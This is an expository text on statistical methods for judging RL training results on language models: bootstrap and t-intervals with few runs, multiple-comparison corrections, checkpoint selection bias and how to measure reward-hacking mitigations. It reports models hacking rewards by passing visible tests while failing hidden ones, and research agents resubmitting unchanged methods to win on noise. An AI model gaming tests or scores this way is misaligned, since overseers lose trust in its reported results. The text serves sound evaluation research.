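With only three runs, the bootstrap has just ten distinct resamples, and drawing 10,000 times only repeats them. If the runs are a, b and c, a resample can contain one run three times (aaa, bbb or ccc), one run twice and another once (six combinations), or each run once.

The average of a bootstrap resample always lies between the lowest and highest runs, so a 95% percentile interval can't extend beyond the observed range. With three runs, the interval is exactly that range. A resample consists entirely of the lowest run with probability $(1/3)^3$, or 3.7%, so discarding the lowest 2.5% of averages still leaves that run's score as the lower end of the interval. The same is true of the highest run at the upper end.

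Such an interval misses the true median whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens one time in four. For a symmetric distribution the median is also the mean, so the "95%" interval contains the true mean 75% of the time.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports bootstrap intervals that run from the lowest result to the highest. Lin trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO with an early-stopping rule. Three runs ended with pass@1 scores of 0.0%, 22.8% and 28.1%, and the bootstrap interval for their average is 0.0% to 28.1%. The gains over plain GRPO with the same seeds were −11.3, +2.7 and +3.7 points, and the interval for the average gain is −11.3 to +3.7 points. Another condition had a single run, which scored 25.9%, so its interval is 25.9% to 25.9%.

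Groups of questions cause the same problem when there are few of them. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, which turns templates of school mathematics problems into many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu drew 100 problems at a time from varying numbers of templates and checked how often 95% intervals contained the score on the whole collection:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary interval | Bootstrap of whole templates |
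|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Resampling whole templates is the right approach and works much better than ignoring the groups, but with only ten templates the intervals still miss the target too often. The bootstrap did worse on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. Its intervals contained the target 53% of the time with 40 tasks from two repositories, and never with 40 tasks from one. Corrections such as CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap are designed for small numbers of groups, but none can estimate variation between groups from a single group.

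Qiu took that variation from other data, estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and widening the ordinary intervals by the factor $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. Coverage was 93% to 98% for pass@1, even with a single repository, but fell as low as 76% for pass@16. The same approach should work for a team that can do only one training run per arm, using an estimate of run noise from similar runs elsewhere, though the team's own recipe may be less stable.

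### A bootstrap interval that excludes zero

Lin's main positive result shows how much the choice of method can matter. Lin trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems in ten short stages with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than GRPO. Scores tended to rise and then collapse within a stage. The result concerns CARE (unrelated to the rubric method of the same name), a set of rules for choosing after each stage which checkpoint to continue from and how long to train next.

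Five runs with CARE averaged a final pass@1 of 9.5%, and five runs without it averaged 4.9%. With the runs paired by seed, the gains were +11.1, +10.2, +1.7, +1.7 and −1.6 points, and the bootstrap gave a 95% interval of +0.4 to +8.9. Because the interval excludes zero, Lin concludes that CARE robustly beats the baseline at this model size.

An exact sign-flip test gives a different answer. If CARE made no difference, swapping the labels "CARE" and "baseline" within a pair would not change the probability of the data, and each swap reverses the sign of one gain. The five gains have $2^5 = 32$ possible sign patterns. Only two of them, the observed pattern and the one with all five gains positive, give a total at least as high as the observed 23.1 points. Two more give a total of −23.1 or lower, so the p-value is 4/32, or 0.125.

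With four positive gains and one negative, the lowest p-value this test can give is 0.125, whatever the sizes of the gains. With five positive gains the lowest is 0.0625, so an experiment with five pairs can never reach 0.05 with this test.

Other intervals for the same five gains also include zero:

| Method | Result for the five gains |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | +0.4 to +8.9 |
| Expanded percentile bootstrap | −0.9 to +10.9 |
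| t-interval | −2.4 to +11.7 (p = 0.14) |
| Exact sign-flip test | p = 0.125 |

The expanded percentile interval is Hesterberg's correction for small samples. It discards fewer of the sorted bootstrap averages from each end, and with five runs it drops only the lowest and highest 0.1%. With three runs it doesn't widen the interval, because the ordinary percentile interval already covers the whole observed range.

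CARE may still work. Its average gain of 4.6 points is large compared with a baseline of 4.9%, but almost all of it comes from two seeds, and the other three average 0.6 points. Lin's other results are also reasons for caution. On the 7-billion-parameter model, CARE's lead fell from 14.1 points with three seeds to about 2 with five. On the smaller model, when GRPO replaced REINFORCE, runs averaged 4.7% with CARE and 6.8% without it.

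### t-intervals, permutation tests and Bayesian intervals

A t-interval is the average gain plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple comes from the t-distribution, which allows for error in the estimated standard deviation, and it grows quickly as the number of runs falls. The percentile bootstrap makes no such allowance, and it also underestimates the standard error itself by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. For normally distributed gains, the approximate consequences are:

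| Pairs of runs | Distinct resamples | True coverage of a "95%" percentile interval | Multiple for a t-interval | Lowest sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 75% | 4.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 35 | 81% | 3.18 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 126 | 85% | 2.78 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 462 | 87% | 2.57 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 90% | 2.26 | 0.002 |

Ma and colleagues published the gain for every seed, so readers can calculate t-intervals and compare them with the hierarchical bootstrap. The three tests are simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, and all figures are in points:

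| Test | Gain with each seed | Hierarchical bootstrap | t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2.2, 3.0, 1.4 | 0.8 to 3.8 | 0.3 to 4.1 |
| WebShop | 2.4, 3.4, 1.4 | 0.9 to 4.2 | −0.2 to 5.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 4.3, 4.6, 3.7 | 2.2 to 6.4 | 3.1 to 5.3 |

For WebShop, only one of the two methods gives an interval that excludes zero. On ScienceWorld, the t-interval is narrower because all three gains come from the same test items, so their spread doesn't reflect question noise. A t-interval across runs supports a claim about the recipe on this test. Extending that claim to new questions also requires the question part of the combined formula.

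Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap's coverage is only approximate with three seeds, and they give more weight to the fact that all nine gains are positive. This would be unlikely by chance, because they trained separate models for each test. However, several WebShop scores, such as 81.74%, don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 1,000 instructions, as they should. Also, with one seed, FACTOR succeeded on 31 instructions where SERL failed and failed on 14 where SERL succeeded, which is a gain of 1.7 points, but the reported scores differ by 2.4. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the numbers are better for comparing intervals than for judging FACTOR.

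Permutation tests, such as the sign-flip test, don't assume any particular distribution. When runs have no natural pairs, the test shuffles the labels across all the runs and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the observed one. Three runs per arm allow only 20 splits, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which compares two training objectives with three seeds each, reports p-values between 0.003 and 0.008 from a t-test. Both calculations can be correct, because the t-test gets its lower p-values by assuming that scores are normally distributed, but six runs are too few to check that assumption.

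This assumption can fail badly in RL. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, one run in 16 accounted for almost all of the average gain. A t-interval or a bootstrap interval from three such runs would probably exclude the true average.

For most comparisons with three to ten runs per arm, the t-interval is the better default, reported alongside the result of every run so that readers can see any outliers. A permutation test is a useful check when there are at least six pairs of runs, or at least four runs in each of two unpaired arms.

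*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that makes these tests easy. It tries every pattern of signs when there are 12 or fewer pairs, resamples whole groups, and calculates several kinds of interval. Its input table has columns for the test item, the model and repeated answers, but none for the training run, so users who want to test a recipe have to enter one average per run in place of the test items. If they enter the questions instead, the p-value will apply to the saved models rather than the recipe.

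A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a uniform prior for a model's accuracy, which makes every value from 0% to 100% equally plausible at the start. After $c$ right answers to $N$ questions, the updated distribution is Beta$(1+c,\ 1+N-c)$, and its middle 95% is the interval.

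Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, given the prior. The method can also give the probability that one model is better than another. If one model solves ten of 30 questions and another solves nine, and we don't know which questions each solved, the probability that the first is better is about 61%. The bootstrap doesn't give this kind of probability, although papers sometimes present it as if it did. Ma and colleagues report a 99.4% chance that FACTOR's gain on ALFWorld is positive, but this is the share of resamples with a positive gain, which is bound to be high with three positive seeds.

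With few runs, a Bayesian analysis has an advantage over a t-interval only if its prior includes information about run noise from other experiments. For normally distributed gains, the standard uninformative prior gives exactly the same interval as the t-interval.

### The dispute over the central limit theorem

By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual values. This justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score. Researchers disagree about how many questions are needed for the approximation to be accurate.

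Miller argues that the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with a large number of questions, and that bootstrapping is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Wang found that a direct formula, the bootstrap and a simple sign test gave consistent results where all three applied.

Bowyer and colleagues accept confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for benchmarks with thousands of questions but advise against them below a few hundred. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, 95% CLT intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time on small tests.

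The failure is most obvious near 0% and 100%. If a model solves none of 30 questions, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If it solves one, two or three, the interval extends below zero. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, avoids both problems:

| Solved, out of 30 | CLT interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
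| 9 | 13.6% to 46.4% | 16.7% to 47.9% |

The difference is small in the middle of the scale but matters more for hack rates, which a good mitigation may push close to zero.

The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. When they repeated the simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the CLT. The Wilson interval uses no prior and also did well, so their criticism of the CLT doesn't depend on accepting Bayesian methods.

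Bowyer and colleagues also argue convincingly that nobody can say in advance exactly how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to calculate and no worse on large tests. For a single score with one answer per question, there is little reason not to use the Wilson interval.

The Wilson formula requires each question to be scored right or wrong, but RL papers usually report averages over many answers per question. For a gain in avg@32 on 30 questions, a t-interval over the 30 differences is reasonable. It multiplies the standard error by 2.05 instead of 1.96, which makes it about 4% wider than the CLT interval.

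The choice between these formulas affects coverage much less than the choice of which noise to include in the interval. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation with 100 questions, using the CLT lowered coverage from 95% to 92.5%. In the example with 500 questions, leaving out run noise would lower coverage to about 68% with three runs per arm and about 52% with one.

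## Multiple comparisons and picking the best result

A 95% confidence interval or a test at the 5% level limits the error rate of one comparison, but most papers on RL methods make many. If a method has no effect and researchers test it on six independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$$

If a method has no real effect, testing it on 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Benchmarks are rarely independent, because the same trained models usually answer all of them and a lucky training run can raise several scores at once. This positive correlation lowers the chance for six tests to between 5% and 26%, but it also makes false positives more likely to occur together. If a method has three significant results out of six, one lucky run may have produced all three.

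### Which comparisons count

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a stated set of comparisons, called the family. Choosing the family takes judgment, but a reasonable rule is to include every comparison that could have led the researchers to make the same claim.

When a model is tested on several benchmarks, the claim determines which tests belong in the family to be corrected together. If the researchers would announce an improvement after a gain on any of six benchmarks, the family includes all six. If they named one benchmark, or the average of all six, as the main result before seeing any scores, they have only one test and need no correction. They also need no correction to claim improvement on every benchmark, provided they require a significant gain on each at the 5% level. If any benchmark has no real gain, its test will be non-significant at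 least 95% of the time, and they can't make the claim.

Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, can be treated as a separate family of comparisons if they only explain a gain that the main comparison has already established. If the researchers used them to decide which version to present as their method, they were part of the search for a good result. The same goes for hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Scoring ten settings on the test set gives ten chances of a lucky score, even if the paper reports only one. Settings tuned on questions outside the test set don't add to the count.

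Unreported results are the hardest case because readers can't count them. Mao and colleagues compared random-reward training with groups of four and eight answers per question. Five of 15 runs with the smaller groups gained more than ten points, and none of the 15 with larger groups did. If all 30 runs were independent, the p-value would be 0.04. But an earlier sweep of 1,224 runs had found nearly equal success rates for the two group sizes, 11.4% and 10.9%. Mao and colleagues reported the sweep and drew no general conclusion about group size. Had they left it out, the later runs would have looked like decent evidence for small groups.

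Some papers state the family of comparisons but not how they chose it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards for agents in simulated worlds, lists 12 designated comparisons in three families. It acknowledges that the list was not preregistered and omits some of the paper's results. Readers can check the correction for those 12 comparisons, but they can't tell whether the results influenced which comparisons were chosen.

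### Three correction procedures

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, $m$, and counts a result as significant only if its p-value is no higher than that. Holm's procedure, from 1979, also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, but it is less strict:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only the results before it are significant.

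The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The share counts as zero when no results are declared significant.

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank $i$ with $0.05 \times i/m$.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit. That result and all those ranked before it are significant, even if some of them were above their own limits.

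Here are the limits for six p-values:

| p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

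Holm's procedure stops at 0.012, which is just above its limit of 0.010. If that p-value had been 0.009, it would have passed under Holm but not under Bonferroni. Both procedures are valid however the tests are correlated, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires tests that are independent or positively correlated.

Benjamini–Hochberg is also easier to abuse than Holm. Suppose the researchers add four comparisons with an untrained model, each with a p-value of 0.001. The family now has ten tests, so the p-value of 0.04 moves to rank 8 and its limit rises to exactly 0.04. All four of the original p-values below 0.05 now pass. Under Holm, only 0.004 of those four would pass, because once the four added results have passed, the limits for the original six tests are the same as before.

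Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to nine language models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. Their uncorrected p-values are about 0.02 to 0.03 by the usual formula, so each gap would have been significant if tested alone.

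These three gaps would still not have been significant if the correction had covered only the eight neighboring pairs. All the other gaps pass easily, so Holm's procedure compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3 whichever set of pairs is used. The gaps might have been significant in a paired test, but Chandrahas had only total scores and could not pair the models by question.

### Seven families and 290 tests

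Mao and colleagues ran 290 tests on their random-reward experiments and grouped them by what was being compared into seven families of 10 to 150 tests. Before correction, 26 of the 290 p-values were at or below 0.05. With Holm's procedure applied within each family, three results remained significant. Two of those also remained significant when the procedure was applied to all 290 tests together.

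Whether the third result is significant depends on which tests the correction covers. The result compares training on ordinary mathematics questions with training on unrelated questions, and its uncorrected p-value is 0.0023. Correcting for the 18 tests in its family raises the p-value to 0.042, but the result is far from significant after correcting for all 290 tests.

Mao and colleagues chose these analyses after seeing the results, and they note that the correction covers only the listed tests, not the earlier choices of settings and hypotheses. They specified a separate family of six tests before running the relevant experiment. One of the six remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.044. This p-value is easier to trust than the 0.042 because the results could not have influenced the choice of tests.

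### Picking the best checkpoint or run

These procedures adjust the threshold for significance. They don't adjust the size of a gain, which is also too large if researchers try several candidates and report the one that scored best. If the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best one exceeds their average by this many standard deviations:

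| Candidates | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

On a 30-question test with eight answers per question, answer noise is about 2.6 points, so the best of ten equally good checkpoints will score about 4 points above their average. If researchers report that checkpoint for their own method and the last checkpoint for the baseline, their method will appear about 4 points better even if the two are equally good.

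Sampling more answers per question shrinks the false gain from picking the best checkpoint but doesn't eliminate it, because a checkpoint can also happen to do well on the particular questions in the test. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect on 75 training runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They repeatedly split the test questions in half, picked the best checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it and by 0.05 points (95% interval −0.22 to +0.34) on the other. The models used greedy decoding, so almost none of this false gain came from randomness in the answers.

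The best checkpoint led the last one by 0.97 points on the full set of questions and by 1.33 points on the half sets. Halving the number of questions increases question noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so if nearly all of the lead were noise, the lead on the half sets would be about $0.97 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.37$ points, which is close to the observed 1.33.

Picking a checkpoint on separate validation questions avoids inflating the test score, but it didn't help much in Chang and colleagues' experiments. With about 300 such questions, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 0.01 points on average. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss scored 0.70 points lower than the last one.

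Checkpoint choice may matter more in RL, where a run can improve and then collapse. In Mao and colleagues' main experiment on arithmetic, 35 of the 96 random-reward runs from the later checkpoints scored at least 50% at some scheduled evaluation, but only 15 scored that high at the end. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) used three training datasets, with 12 cases for each, and reports that keeping the last checkpoint was the best strategy in only 2, 2 and 3 cases. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the paper compared at least four strategies, and if they were all equally good, each would win about three cases or fewer on average. The paper's own strategy won nine of 12 cases with one of the datasets, which is harder to attribute to chance.

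Researchers who select a checkpoint can avoid the bias by using a fixed rule and separate data. *PragReST* (2026), a paper on training models to understand implied meaning, selected the GRPO checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a specially generated set of questions. The set was the same for every checkpoint of a model and shared no questions with the four test benchmarks.

The same arithmetic applies to picking the best training run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of ten will typically beat the average by 2.3 points. Mao and colleagues show that choosing one of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information about the right answers, but they note that a single bit is enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one. The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs, so comparing one method's best of eight runs with another's best of four favors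 the first.

### The winner's curse

Even a team that runs a single experiment can be subject to selection if people hear about it only when the result is significant. Suppose a method has a true gain of 2 points and experiments measure it with a standard error of 2.5. A measured gain has to reach 4.9 points to be significant, so every significant gain is at least 2.9 points too high. This is the winner's curse. If $\Delta$ is the true gain, $s$ the standard error and $c$ the smallest significant gain, the average of the significant gains is

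$$\Delta + s\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{c-\Delta}{s}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution. For a true gain of 2 points, this gives:

| Standard error | Smallest significant gain | Chance of a significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 98% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 52% | 2.8 |
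| 2.5 | 4.9 | 12% | 6.1 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 6% | 12.0 |

With a standard error of 2.5 points and a true gain of 2, the typical significant result is 6 points, three times the true gain. The number of runs required is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a replication planned around a gain of 6 points would have about a ninth of the runs it needs and would probably fail even though the method works.

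Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the exaggeration worse. A Bonferroni correction for six tests raises the smallest significant gain in this example from 4.9 to 6.6 points and the average significant gain from 6.1 to 7.6. The correction is still worth making because it reduces false claims, but estimating an effect's size fairly requires collecting new data or publishing every result.

### Unequal tuning and shared test sets

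Suppose a team tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, scores them all on the test set, and reports the best score for each method. If the settings are equally good and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, selection alone gives the new method an average advantage of 2.8 points. If the team tries 20 settings for both methods, selection inflates both scores equally on average, so the comparison is fair. If it tries 20 for its own method and five for the baseline, the average advantage is still about 1 point.

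Tuning on separate questions prevents this false gain, but the comparison can still be unfair. Better settings really do improve a model, so a tuned method may beat an untuned baseline on any set of questions even if the method itself is no better.

Selection also happens across research groups when many of them use the same public test. Each group may score only a few models on AIME 2024, but later groups tend to adopt and build on the methods that did well on it, so over time the field favors methods that suit those 30 questions. No statistical correction can account for this, because nobody knows how many comparisons have been made. The only good check is to test on new questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found smaller leads on AIME 2025, which is consistent with such selection, although 30 questions are too few to establish it.

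### Automated search

A search program can try far more candidates than a human team. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested 240 reward functions for small RL agents in grid worlds. An adaptive search algorithm proposed half of them and the other half were random. Metoyer scored each reward function with three training runs on each of two tasks, then re-evaluated the top three from each half with ten fresh seeds per task. The score is the average success rate over training:

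| Search method | Score during search | Score with fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| Adaptive | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| Adaptive | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

During the search, every adaptive finalist scored higher than every random one, but rerunning them on fresh seeds completely reversed that order. The winner's curse would explain why the adaptive finalists' scores fell, but it should have lowered the random finalists' scores too, and those rose. Metoyer suggests that the different seeds may have contributed, but did not test either explanation.

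Metoyer then picked one winner from each half by its score with fresh seeds, which was another round of selection. In a final test with 20 new seeds per task, the adaptive winner scored 0.59 and the random winner 0.58, down from 0.63, averaged over the same two tasks. The final tests, which Metoyer had fixed along with their two Holm families before the search began, showed no significant difference between the winners on these tasks.

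AI agents now run the same kind of search over training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

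Chen and colleagues note that the top score is the best of roughly 150 methods and therefore biased upwards. If 150 methods were equally good, the best would lead the average by about 2.6 standard deviations of scoring noise. They dealt with this by using different tests at each stage:

| Test | What the agents knew | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks | Names and scores, but no test questions | Search |
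| One held-out benchmark | Nothing | Choice among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated audit in conversation | Not part of their score | Final test |

Choosing a method by its held-out score also biases that score. So for the held-out result, they report the method that had already scored highest in the search, which beat the untrained model on all ten problems. For the final audits, they picked the method with the best held-out score, and it beat the untrained model on almost every problem and conversation length. They did not use audit scores to select anything, so the audit results on these small models are free of selection bias.

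Some other results in the paper don't have this protection. In one experiment, an agent tried more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, optimizing the Petri score directly. The best attempt reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, but that is the maximum over all the attempts. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. The best agent method won on every problem. But the humans had only about four ideas per problem and couldn't revise them after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

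Agents can also deliberately exploit noise. Chen and colleagues' monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method. An evaluator could remove the incentive by averaging the scores of identical submissions instead of keeping the highest, but the best score from 150 honest attempts would still be biased upward.

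A separate final test protects against lucky results, but not against a flaw that all the tests share. If every benchmark rewards the same wrong behavior, a method can pass all of them by producing that behavior. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people supervising them notice.

### Does correction cost too much power?

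Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. An experiment with 80% power for a single test has 56% after a Bonferroni correction for six tests and 17% after one for 290. Small experiments already have little power, so a common objection is that correction makes exploratory work impossible. However, the amount of data needed to restore 80% power grows slowly with the number of tests, to about 1.5 times as much for six tests and 2.7 times as much for 290.

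Some results that seem to lose significance because of the correction could not have been significant without it. In one comparison by Mao and colleagues, a later checkpoint scored 81 points higher than an early one after training with correct rewards, and the score rose in all four seeds. The corrected p-value was 0.875. But their exact test can't give a p-value below 0.125 with four pairs, so the result could not have been significant even as the only test in the paper. A paired t-test on the same four differences gives a p-value of about 0.001, which would stay significant after correction for all 12 tests in that family, but the t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed.

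The objection is strongest when a team is screening many ideas and can tolerate some false leads. Suppose it tests 100 variants, ten of which work, with 80% power for each:

| Procedure | Real effects found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 4.5 |
| Bonferroni | 2.5 | less than 0.1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 4 | 0.2 |
| No correction, then a retest of the hits with new runs | 6.4 | 0.2 |

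Without correction, more than a third of the apparent discoveries are false. Retesting the 12 or 13 apparent discoveries takes only about an eighth more data, produces as few false positives as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and finds more of the real effects. The retest needs new training runs, and preferably new questions, because the original ones influenced which results were selected.

Exploratory work doesn't need a correction for multiple comparisons if the researchers report how many variants they tried and present apparent improvements as candidates. If they claim that a particular variant works, they need to either correct for the whole search or run a new test of that variant.

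## Measuring a reduction in reward hacking

A claim that a mitigation works needs the same protection against chance as a claim about test scores. Accuracy usually varies around a typical value from run to run, but reward hacking tends to reinforce itself. In some runs, a response that exploits a flaw earns the full reward, the update makes similar responses more likely, and soon most responses exploit the flaw. In other runs, the model never finds the flaw and keeps solving problems legitimately. Still other runs collapse, and the model stops solving problems by any means.

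The average hacking rate over several training runs may be far from the rate in any single run. In an appendix to the HACKTRACE paper, Jiang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to write short Python functions. The prompt included one test, and the reward depended almost entirely on passing it, so a model could hack the reward by returning the answer that the test expected. Hidden tests checked whether the function worked. In ten runs without a mitigation, the final models passed the visible test but failed a hidden one on an average of 67% of the evaluation problems. That share was at least 88% in seven runs and below 9% in the other three.

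### What to count

Researchers use at least five measures, and each can mislead in its own way:

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hack rate per response | Hacks as a share of all responses | A model that never produces an answer gets a perfect zero |
| Hack share of passes | Hacks as a share of the responses that pass the visible tests | It falls when honest passes increase, even if hacks don't decrease |
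| Share of runs that hack | Training runs whose hack rate exceeds a chosen limit | It depends on the limit, and each run is only one observation |
| Step of onset | The first training step at which the hack rate exceeds the limit | Runs that never hack have no onset |
| True performance | Tasks the model really solves, with the loophole closed | A model can solve more tasks and still hack when it gets the chance |

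When Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) test their models on ordinary programming problems in *Countdown-Code*, they report the percentage of passing solutions that are hacks. They argue that a model that fails every visible test would otherwise have a hack rate of zero without having shown any resistance to hacking. That is a good reason, but this percentage can fall even when the model hacks just as often. Suppose a model hacks 20 of 100 problems and solves 20 honestly, and a new training method raises the honest solutions to 60 while the model still hacks 20. Hacks fall from 50% to 25% of passes. Reporting the number of hacks, honest passes and failures lets readers calculate hacks as a share of both passes and all problems.

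Researchers also have to decide whether a failed exploit counts as a hack. Jiang and colleagues collected 15,200 attempts at programming problems on which the model could edit the tests. The model took a shortcut in 16.3% of them, but only 2.2% were successful exploits, which passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. A paper could report either figure as "the hack rate".

The training step at which hacking begins is a useful measure when nearly every run eventually hacks. *SimHack* (2026), which presents a tool for predicting reward hacking before training, uses this measure to compare the risk of different recipes. If a run ends without hacking, we know only that hacking would have begun later, if at all. Leaving such runs out of the average discards the mitigation's best results. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still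 alive when a study ends. The log-rank test, a method from survival analysis, can compare the onset of hacking in two arms without discarding any runs.

A low hack rate is hard to interpret unless true performance is reported with it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested a mitigation on small RL agents, mostly with one seed, and found no hacking in some short runs. It warns that this may partly reflect too little training, because an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

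### Ten runs with a penalty and ten without

Jiang and colleagues repeated their Python experiment with a penalty. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, estimated the probability that each solution was a hack, and the training subtracted ten times that probability from the reward. (This was an older kind of probe, not the HACKTRACE monitor.) After 120 training steps, they tested every model on 60 problems and sorted the runs into three groups:

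- A run had collapsed if the model passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of the problems.
- It was hacking if the pass rate on the visible test exceeded the pass rate on all tests by more than 30 points.
- Otherwise it was honest.

Separating collapsed runs from honest ones was justified. In another version of the experiment, the model without a penalty ended up solving nothing, and judging it only by the gap between its two pass rates would have made it look honest.

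The pass rates below are percentages for the visible test and for all tests:

| Seed | No penalty: visible / all | Outcome | Penalty: visible / all | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 / 2 | Hacking | 55 / 38 | Honest |
| 1 | 0 / 0 | Collapsed | 42 / 23 | Honest |
| 2 | 97 / 2 | Hacking | 47 / 37 | Honest |
| 3 | 93 / 2 | Hacking | 47 / 38 | Honest |
| 4 | 98 / 2 | Hacking | 0 / 0 | Collapsed |
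| 5 | 0 / 0 | Collapsed | 68 / 35 | Hacking |
| 6 | 100 / 2 | Hacking | 55 / 45 | Honest |
| 7 | 100 / 2 | Hacking | 92 / 7 | Hacking |
| 8 | 90 / 2 | Hacking | 45 / 35 | Honest |
| 9 | 8 / 0 | Honest | 52 / 27 | Honest |

Seven runs hacked without the penalty and two with it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the penalty made no difference. Nine of the 20 runs hacked. If the penalty had no effect, those nine would be scattered at random over the two arms, and the chance that exactly $k$ of them fall in the penalty arm is

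$$\frac{\binom{9}{k}\binom{11}{10-k}}{\binom{20}{10}}$$

For $k$ of 0, 1 and 2 this adds up to 3.5%. Including the equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it, so the p-value is 0.070. Honest runs rose from one to seven, and the same calculation for them gives a p-value of 0.020. Whether the result is significant therefore depends on whether we count hacking runs or honest ones.

The average scores give two more answers:

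| Measure | No penalty | Penalty | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that hacked | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.070 (Fisher) |
| Honest runs | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.020 (Fisher) |
| Visible pass but hidden failure | 67% | 22% | 0.013 (t-test) |
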